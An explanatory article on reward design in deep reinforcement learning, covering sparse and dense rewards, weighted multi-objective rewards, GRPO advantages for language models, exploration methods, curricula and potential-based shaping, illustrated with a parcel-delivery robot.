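# Sparse Rewards and Hand-Tuned Reward Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning

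## How rewards, returns and weights work in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that grades the results. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the field, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it as learning "how to map situations to actions" to maximise the reward. The two features they single out are that the learner has to find good actions by trial and error and that an action can affect rewards that arrive much later. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to map situations to actions. Engineers use it to train robots, and AI companies use it to train language models to reason.

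Reinforcement learning is attractive because the designer does not need to know how to solve the problem. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer only has to be able to rate solutions, so the trained system can become better than any human at the task. However, the rating has to be right. Most researchers never face this difficulty because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward already written. Anyone who builds a system for a real application has to write the reward, which usually has to cover several aims.

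### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels through an office building should reach its destination, save time and avoid collisions. These are the usual concerns in robot navigation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists goal, collision and time as the essential components of navigation rewards. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) found arrival rewards and collision penalties in every work it covered, and time penalties in some.

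The robot is the agent. At each time step it is in some state, which here means its position, speed and sensor readings, and it takes an action, such as turning left or braking. The environment then produces the next state and a reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy, which usually gives each possible action $a$ in state $s$ a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Each delivery attempt is an episode, which ends at the recipient's door, in a crash or at a time limit.

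Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, and most algorithms discount later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Roy gives a rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means roughly 100 steps. If arrival earns 10, an arrival 100 steps away adds about 3.7 to the return at the start of the trip, and one 500 steps away adds less than 0.07. Discounting therefore favours fast deliveries even without a time penalty, and it makes a long delivery almost worthless when the robot sets out. Because people and doors move, the same policy earns different returns on different days. Training aims to increase the expected return, which is the average over many such episodes.

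### From rewards to behaviour

Policy gradient methods raise the expected return $J$ by adjusting the policy directly. The agent runs some episodes, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than usual more likely and the ones that turned out worse less likely. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

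The left side is the direction in which to change the parameters. The logarithm term on the right is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the action scored than a baseline. Its sign determines whether the update encourages or discourages the action, and its size determines by how much. The usual baseline is the policy's expected return from that state. If trips through a junction normally return 4 and the robot turns left and gets 6, the left turn has an advantage of +2. Subtracting such a baseline is meant to reduce noise in the update, and Roy shows that it leaves the update unchanged on average.

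The reward enters this formula only through $A$. Whatever else the designer had in mind does not reach the policy.

A table with one row per state could hold the policy for a toy problem. The robot's camera alone can produce more images than any computer could list, so a neural network with a fixed number of parameters replaces the table. The network can also generalise, so after learning to slow down for a trolley in one corridor, the robot may slow down for one in a corridor it has never seen. According to *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), generalisation requires an update computed on one state to change the policy in other states too, an effect the paper calls interference.

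Interference also makes training less predictable, because it can occur where the designer doesn't want it. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this in DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. In a typical run, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states, an effect called policy churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other during training. The 2022 paper also found that churn drives much of the agent's exploration, and that reducing it can hurt performance. Still, churn is a reason to doubt that a small change to a reward will have a small, local effect on behaviour.

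### Sparse and dense, metric and proxy

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. The standard example is a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 at every other step. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, such as a small reward for every metre gained towards the door. A constant penalty of 0.01 per step is never zero, but it isn't dense in this sense, because a robot that has not found the door receives the same penalty whichever way it turns.

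Language models also often train on sparse rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a program checks the model's final answer against the correct one and gives the entire response a single reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The reward used in training need not be the measure by which the designer judges the result. An operator might judge the delivery robot by the share of parcels that arrive within ten minutes and without a collision. That is the task metric. The separation goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who called the designer's measure "fitness" to keep it apart from the agent's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automating reward design, writes the resulting problem as

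$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right]$$

where $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure produces from it, and $F$ is the task metric. Its example is a robot arm that must lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The training reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric counts successful holds, so eight successes in ten attempts give $F = 0.8$.

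The formula implies that the best training reward need not equal the task metric, as Singh and colleagues argued. The best reward also depends on the learning procedure, because $\mathcal{A}$ determines what result a reward produces. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another.

A training reward that stands in for what the designer wants is a proxy reward. A shaping reward has a narrower job, which is to guide learning without measuring the outcome. It is easy to mistake any dense term for shaping, and the mobile robot in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) shows why that is wrong. One of its rewards depends on the outcome of the trip. Others score the robot at every step on its speed and on how closely it follows a planned path, and the designers want those things for their own sake, since a robot that keeps to its path is predictable to the people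 around it. Only the payment for progress along the path is shaping. (It has a special form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

### Several aims, one number

The delivery robot has three aims, so its reward has three terms. Let $r_1$ be 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, $r_2$ be −1 at every step, and $r_3$ be −1 at each collision and 0 otherwise. An ordinary step produces the vector (0, −1, 0), and a step with a collision produces (0, −1, −1). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of vector reward, with one entry per objective, as its basic description of a multi-objective problem.

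Vectors do not always rank policies. Consider two imaginary ones, a brisk policy and a careful policy, with these averages per trip:

| | Arrival rate | Steps | Collisions | Score, collision weight 5 | Score, collision weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 98% | 120 | 0.05 | 8.35 | 6.10 |
| Careful | 95% | 200 | 0.01 | 7.45 | 7.00 |

The brisk policy wins on arrivals and time and loses on collisions. If no other policy beats either of them on one objective without losing on another, both belong to the Pareto front, and the averages alone give no reason to prefer one. Most algorithms need a single number, so the designer supplies one by scalarisation, nearly always with a weighted sum:

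$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The two right-hand columns of the table use weights of 10 for arrival and 0.01 per step, and omit discounting to keep the arithmetic short. The brisk policy scores higher with a collision weight of 5 and the careful policy with 50, so the ranking reverses somewhere between those weights even though neither policy has changed.

Weighting the rewards at each step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end, because sums and averages are linear. If $\mathbf{V}$ is the vector of expected returns, one entry per objective, the expected return of the weighted reward is $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{V}$. Hayes and colleagues describe a weight as how much one unit of value on an objective contributes to the total. So if the designer measures time in seconds instead of steps without adjusting the weight, the weighted reward changes.

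The listed weight of a reward component may also be only part of its effective weight. *Hybrid DQN-TD3 Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) lists weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the components of a robot's reward, alongside a collision penalty of 1.0 and a time penalty of 0.01. The term for smooth paths already contains a factor of 0.1, so any weight applied to the term multiplies that factor. Such numbers come mostly from practice rather than theory. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, training typically starts with equal weights, which the designer then adjusts to the task.

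Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Hayes and colleagues have the weights sum to 1. The scale of the reward still affects how well a neural network learns. *D3DWA* (2026), which trains a robot to adjust its own motion planner, divides every reward by 100 to keep the values that the network has to predict within a range it can track.

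### The same arithmetic in language models

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The reward is again a sum. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for placing the reasoning inside set tags. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for a later version DeepSeek added a third term, the share of words in the target language. This term slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the weighted sum above for the general case.

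What differs is the baseline. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network to estimate expected returns. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm compares them with one another. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

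that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response shares this value. If 8 of 16 responses are correct under a 1-or-0 reward, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for every response and the group teaches the model nothing. The standard deviation is then zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, to avoid dividing by zero.

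The division is the contested part of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it inflates the advantages on questions where the responses vary little in correctness, and reports a proposal to drop it. Without the division, however, a rare correct answer to a hard question counts for less, and that may be the answer worth learning from. With several rewards, the division can also hide how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues take two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. When one response earns nothing and the other earns a single reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. When the other response earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because the division removes the difference in scale.

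### Faithful or learnable

Roy requires that a reward let the agent learn efficiently and lead to the behaviour the designer intended. These requirements often conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same conflict as a range. Rewards at one end are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, while those at the other end, such as a flag for task completion, are well aligned but can be too sparse for a policy to learn from.

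A sparse but faithful reward can be enough. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on little more than whether its answers were right, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its starting accuracy probably mattered a great deal, because a model that already solves some problems will produce correct answers for the algorithm to reinforce. A delivery robot that begins with random motor commands may never reach the door, in which case a faithful reward for arrival would always be zero. Its designer will want to add a reward for progress, and perhaps another for keeping clear of walls. Each addition makes the overall reward easier to learn from, but it also needs a weight, and training can increase it without a parcel being delivered.

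## Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

A delivery robot that starts with random motor commands and earns a reward only at the right door must first reach that door at least once, which is the exploration problem. The learning algorithm must then determine which of several hundred actions helped, which is the credit assignment problem. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on language models that carry out long tasks, treats both as fundamental challenges of learning from sparse rewards. The two problems need different remedies, and better credit assignment is of little use to an agent that has never succeeded.

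### Twenty correct choices in a row

A chain of 20 binary choices illustrates the exploration problem. At each position, one option moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is a 1 at the far end. An agent that chooses at random gets there with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. If an episode took one minute, the first success would take about two years on average, and a 21st choice would double the wait. Credit assignment is trivial here, because every action in a successful episode was necessary. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same kind of chain, called a "combination lock", to show that the losses from random exploration can grow exponentially with episode length.

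Policy gradient methods get stuck on the chain because episodes that all return 0 give no direction for improving the policy. Computing the gradient exactly, instead of estimating it from episodes, does not solve the problem. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions, where the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. If the chain is long enough, the size of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 600$ that is less than $10^{-71}$, although the policy is far from optimal. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that the gradient vanishes as the chance of any reward approaches zero.

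No algorithm can avoid the exponential cost on every task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm, any number of actions $A$ and any episode length $T$, there is a task on which the algorithm needs at least

$$T\left(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1\right)$$

time steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With two actions and 20 steps, that comes to 524,287 episodes. The theorem assumes a fixed episode length and an environment without randomness. It is also a worst-case result, so it guarantees only that each algorithm has some task this hard. In the proof's hard task, a single sequence of actions earns a reward, and the algorithm may have to try almost all the others first.

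The 20-choice chain is easier than that if the agent can see its position. An agent that remembers which choice ended the last episode makes at most one mistake per position, so it succeeds by its 21st episode. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* likewise notes that algorithms with systematic exploration solve its chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the chain's length. The million-episode wait therefore comes from exploring at random, as most deep reinforcement learning does.

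### Joints, pixels and tokens

Systematic exploration is harder in real tasks, partly because there are so many possible actions. If a robot has 12 joints and each can move forwards, move backwards or hold still, it has $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible actions at every step. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible two-token responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that without further assumptions a learner would have to enumerate the exponentially large space of responses.

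Learning from pixels causes a different problem, because an agent may never receive the same image twice and so cannot simply keep a list of the situations it has tried. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower bound for such problems that grows like $K^H$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps. The bound holds even when the learner chooses from a small set of value functions.

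Jiang and colleagues call these hard cases "fairly pathological" and identify a kind of structure that excludes them. Their measure, the Bellman rank, is roughly the number of independent ways a value estimate can be wrong. If a few hidden situations generate all the images, and the value estimates depend only on the current image, the rank is at most the number of situations. The number of episodes their algorithm needs is polynomial in the rank, the episode length and the number of actions, however many distinct images there are. However, the algorithm is computationally intractable for large sets of value functions such as neural networks.

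Deep reinforcement learning often succeeds anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, for five million steps on each of 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks, and it found an optimal policy in 95. On the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$. The reason they offer is that in about two thirds of the tasks, the action that scores best when the agent plays randomly afterwards is also the optimal action. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51.

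The same analysis separates the effect of rare rewards from that of delayed ones. Suppose the chain gave one point for every correct choice before the first mistake, but gave all the points at the end of the episode. A correct first choice followed by random play would then earn almost 2 points on average, and a wrong one would earn 0. The agent could learn the first choice in a handful of episodes and move on to the second. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their measure of difficulty barely depends on the length of such a chain, despite the delay. If the chain instead gives a single all-or-nothing reward, the difficulty is as bad as in the worst case.

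### When every response fails

Language models trained with GRPO show the same failure in a form that is easy to calculate, since a group of responses with equal rewards teaches the model nothing. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is useless with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, notes. The first term covers groups that are entirely correct and the second covers groups that are entirely wrong.

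| Success rate per response | Useless groups of 8 | Useless groups of 16 | Useless groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success and give no gradient. Larger groups help, but a group of 64 takes four times as much compute to generate and still contains no success more than half the time. The problem also affects methods other than GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a question without a single correct response contributes nothing under three other policy gradient methods, including its own.

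Such questions are common. Koyluoglu found that a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, got either none or all of eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems. More attempts do not always help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set, and it produced at least one correct answer on fewer than half of the problems.

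Groups whose rewards are all equal can also hinder training. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examined this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. With no reward signal, the penalty dominated the updates and mainly restricted how far the model could move.

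### Deciding which actions deserve credit

Once some attempts succeed, credit assignment starts to matter. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces detours and harmless mistakes along with the useful steps. These errors in credit tend to average out over many responses, but this takes time, especially in long tasks.

Several methods try to give finer credit without changing the reward. VinePPO (2024) generates a few continuations from just before and just after a reasoning step, and uses the change in their success rate as the step's advantage. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses the ratio of the probability of success after an action to the probability before it. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its own work and cites certain turns as critical, and the algorithm compares the actions in those turns across successful and failed attempts.

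Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether such methods work when every attempt fails. Their task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of a given branch. With three branches of three nodes, the model began with a success rate of about 20%. It learned the task with all four methods they tried, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than a plain variant of GRPO. With ten branches of ten nodes, the model's success rate began at zero and stayed there under every method, even though VinePPO ran for about five times as long as the GRPO variant.

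A step's advantage is the change in success rate from before the step to after it, so if both rates are zero, the advantage is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the progress of each step using stronger models that already solved the larger graphs 65% or 85% of the time. At least about half of the step advantages were then nonzero, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one in training for their estimates to be useful.

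### Bonuses for exploration

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, so that it has something to learn from before it finds the task reward. One common version, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to predict the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The prediction error can serve as the bonus because it is small in familiar states and large in new ones. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent returns to it, which leaves the task reward as the main incentive.

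In an older experiment in *PC-PG* (2020), an agent had to choose between two long combination locks, with a $10^{-H}$ chance of reaching a high reward at the end of a lock of length $H$ through random play. One lock gave a reward of 5 and the other gave 2, with no indication of which was which. PPO with the novelty bonus found the larger reward in about half of its runs. That is far better than choosing every action at random, but an agent that opens only one lock also has a 50% chance of picking the better one.

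A novelty bonus is another reward term, so it needs its own weight. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, note that novelty bonuses require careful manual balancing against the task reward. If the weight is too small, the agent may never find the goal, and if it is too large, the agent may keep looking for novelty after finding the goal.

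A simpler kind of bonus, the entropy bonus, has worked poorly for language models. It rewards a model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. Qu and colleagues tried it on problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually obtained some reward on about 6% of these problems, and adding the bonus did not noticeably increase that share. With the bonus, the model's choices became increasingly random, and training never recovered. Varying the tokens more is not the same as finding a new approach to a proof, so this result provides little evidence about bonuses that reward new approaches.

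### Learning from failures by changing the goal

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels a failed attempt with a goal it did reach. According to Prakash and Buvanesh, this makes episodes useful that would otherwise provide no signal. If the delivery robot sets out for room 12 and ends up at room 7, the algorithm stores the trip a second time as a successful delivery to room 7. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching room 7 can help it reach room 12.

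In the 20-choice chain, about 500 of 1,000 random episodes get past the first choice, 250 get past the second and one gets past the tenth. Relabelling these episodes with the positions they reached can teach the agent to cover the first part of the chain. Once the agent reliably makes the first ten choices, random play completes the remaining ten about once in 1,024 episodes, compared with about once in a million for the full chain.

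Relabelling needs goals that the agent can reach by accident and a reward that the algorithm can recompute for each one. Positions in a building meet both conditions, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually does not, because there is no obvious useful problem that it answers correctly. Even in a building, relabelling may teach the robot a lot about nearby rooms without helping it reach a room behind a heavy door.

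### Starting from a demonstration

Demonstrations can shorten the search. If an expert makes the first 15 choices on the chain, the agent has to find only the last five, and random play succeeds on average once in 32 episodes. With language models, the equivalent is to put a prefix of a correct solution in the prompt. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) did this on hard mathematics problems and raised the average reward from 0.091 with no prefix to 0.790 with the longest one.

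That figure measures success with help, and the model also has to learn to succeed without it. Qu and colleagues trained on an equal mix of hard problems with and without the beginning of a human solution, using the shortest beginning that let the model succeed at least once. The share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than in runs that mixed in easy problems instead. In competition mathematics, single-attempt accuracy reached up to 58%, compared with 48% for the original model.

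They also tested why the skill transferred by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. It then did better on problems with help and worse on those without. They suggest that a model normally goes back over the earlier steps, which teaches it to succeed from points it could reach alone. Training the model to copy the human solutions directly worked less well. After long training, it memorised the solutions and explored little, while shorter training left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

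The main weakness of demonstrations is that somebody must already know how to solve the task. They also direct the search towards the expert's approach, which is a disadvantage if reinforcement learning is supposed to find a better one.

### Easier tasks first

A curriculum starts with tasks the agent sometimes solves and relies on what the agent learns from them to make harder tasks possible. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this was the only approach that worked on their large graphs. They filled half the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes, without changing the reward or the algorithm. The model then learned to solve graphs with ten branches of ten nodes.

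The choice of easier task mattered. A model trained on graphs with only two branches learned to check two branches and stop. One trained on graphs with branches of two nodes learned to look up the answer in a list instead of searching. Neither kind of training helped with the large graphs. Training on a mixture of all the sizes worked, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the right difficulty in advance.

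Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Adding 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones produced faster gains at first, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of the rest. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, and an unrelated one slowed learning considerably. The two papers are compatible if the benefit of easier problems depends on how many skills they share with the hard ones, because the same search procedure solves all star graphs, while two competition problems may have almost nothing in common.

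A curriculum can also save computation by choosing questions on which success is uncertain. *DAPO* (2025) generates extra responses and discards groups that are all right or all wrong. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which questions will produce mixed results before generating any responses. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 41.6% with random selection and to 42.9% with Koyluoglu's method. DAPO needed about twice as many responses to reach the same accuracy. However, as Koyluoglu notes, no selection method can create a gradient on a question the model never answers correctly; it can only shift effort to other questions.

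### When a success flag is enough

How hard it is to learn from a sparse reward depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. Xie and colleagues argue that success criteria for robot tasks are easy to define but too sparse for effective training. Their example is a robot that must travel two metres within ten seconds while keeping its motor torque below a safe limit. Their concern is reasonable for a policy that starts from random movements, but it does not hold for sparse rewards in general.

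A model can learn from sparse rewards if it already succeeds some of the time, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did when its training began. On Prakash and Buvanesh's small graphs, a starting success rate of 20% was enough for every method to work. At that rate, about two thirds of their five-response groups would contain at least one success. Koyluoglu improved a model's programming with a reward given only when a program passed every test. Even a very low success rate may be enough if training is long enough. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the model learned quickly.

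Foster and colleagues give this dependence a mathematical form. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives to a response and the probability that the pretrained model gives to it:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a response, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model. If the best policy gives a correct proof with probability 0.5 and the pretrained model does so with probability one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. An algorithm provably must generate at least on the order of this many responses, unless a strong KL penalty lowers that minimum. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of responses that need grading, but the algorithm must still generate them. The proof of this bound covers a simplified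 class of policies and a learner that can only sample responses from the model, so the exact bound may not carry over to a full neural network.

The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot. If a pretrained policy already reaches the door in one trip out of five, a reward for arrival may be enough. A policy that never arrives needs a demonstration, an easier route or some reward along the way. However, pretraining does not solve the problem for every reward term. A competent robot rarely collides with anything, so it rarely receives the penalty meant to teach it caution.

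## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

If a robot never reaches the door, designers can reward it for getting closer. Such shaping rewards are routine. According to *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), designers of robots for tight spaces commonly balance distance bonuses against the other reward terms by intuition. With weights chosen this way, the policy with the highest return may not be the one that delivers the most parcels.

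### Pacing in front of the door

Suppose the robot earns 10 for arriving and 1 for every step that brings it closer to the door, while a step back costs nothing. It starts 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. Going straight to the door is then worth about 26. A robot that steps forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.$$

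The best policy is to go to the door and pace in front of it, which earns a return of about 58. A better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner.

Reducing the bonus below about 0.2 per step makes delivering the parcel the best policy again. That limit depends on the arrival reward and the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it falls to about 0.02, so a designer who raises the discount factor without changing the weights can bring the loop back.

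In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tried such a bonus on an agent that had to cross a small grid while seeing only the squares near it. They calculated that moving back and forth between two squares could earn a discounted total of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned the task.

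The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that a shaping reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles and collect the reward instead of reaching the goal. An agent riding in a circle moves toward a distant goal about half the time, so it can keep collecting the reward if moving away carries no penalty.

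### Charging for the way back

The bicycle prompted Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) to look for shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. In their solution, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the delivery robot, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the door. Moving from 20 steps away to 19 then earns $0.99 \times (-19) + 20 = 1.19$, and moving back earns $0.99 \times (-20) + 19 = -0.80$.

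The proof consists of adding up these rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these terms cancel, as do those for every other state between the first and the last. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true of an endless episode if the potential is bounded, because the last term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy that starts from $s_0$, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies or which one is best.

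If the robot starts 20 steps from the door, that amount is 20. A round trip between 20 and 19 steps away earns about 0.40 in shaping rewards, and repeating it forever earns 20 in total. Going to the door also earns 20, plus the reward for arrival. The theorem implies that no policy can raise its return by looping, although, as Bahrpeyma points out, a loop can still earn shaping reward.

Multiplying the potential by five changes the constant from 20 to 100 but doesn't change the ranking of policies. The weight on a potential-based term therefore can't affect which policy is best, whereas the weight on the simple progress bonus could.

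Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment and its rewards, no other kind of reward for transitions between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other kinds can still be harmless in a particular environment, as a progress bonus of 0.1 was for the robot, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure.

### When it pays to end an episode

The proof requires a potential of zero in every state that ends an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step exists to subtract what the last one added. Suppose the robot's potential is 20 minus its distance from the door, and the designer forgets to set it to zero after a crash. A crash five steps from the door then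 leaves about 13 in the return. This exceeds a collision penalty of 5, so crashing there ranks above staying put.

Researchers disagree about what potential to use when an episode stops at a time limit. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero in this case too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the last state as an ordinary one and accept a small error, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential in their 324-step episodes.

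When the only reward is for reaching the goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and keeps non-zero final potentials to try to speed up learning, but this gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

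Ordinary bonuses and penalties follow no such rule, so they can change whether ending an episode increases the total reward. Suppose a delivery takes 200 steps, arrival gives a reward of 10 and a crash gives −5. Ignoring discounting, a time penalty of 0.01 per step makes the delivery worth 8. If the penalty is 0.1, the delivery is worth −10 and crashing on the first step is worth −5.1, so the robot does best by crashing immediately. A per-step bonus can instead encourage the robot to prolong the episode. If it receives 0.1 for every step clear of the walls, with no time penalty, then loitering until a 500-step limit is worth 50, while delivering the parcel is worth 30.

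Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect. Müller and Kudenko show that it amounts to shaping with a constant potential, which preserves the best policy only if the final reward makes up for the constants the agent no longer receives once the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1 per step, the robot would have to receive 10 on the last step, whether it arrived or crashed, to match the discounted value of the later bonuses it gives up by stopping.

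### The same best policy, but harder to find

The theorem guarantees that shaping with a potential doesn't change which policy is best, but a learning algorithm may still find that policy slowly or never. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how shaping affects learning with PPO on a nine-by-nine grid crossed by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path through the gap. Agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without shaping. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit, although it has the same guarantee.

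It also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were negative, and the lava's potential had to be zero, so stepping into the lava gave a large one-time reward. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a full episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent still acting almost at random has not learned this yet. The theorem covers only the final ranking of policies, so it does not prevent damage during training, which matters to anyone training a physical robot.

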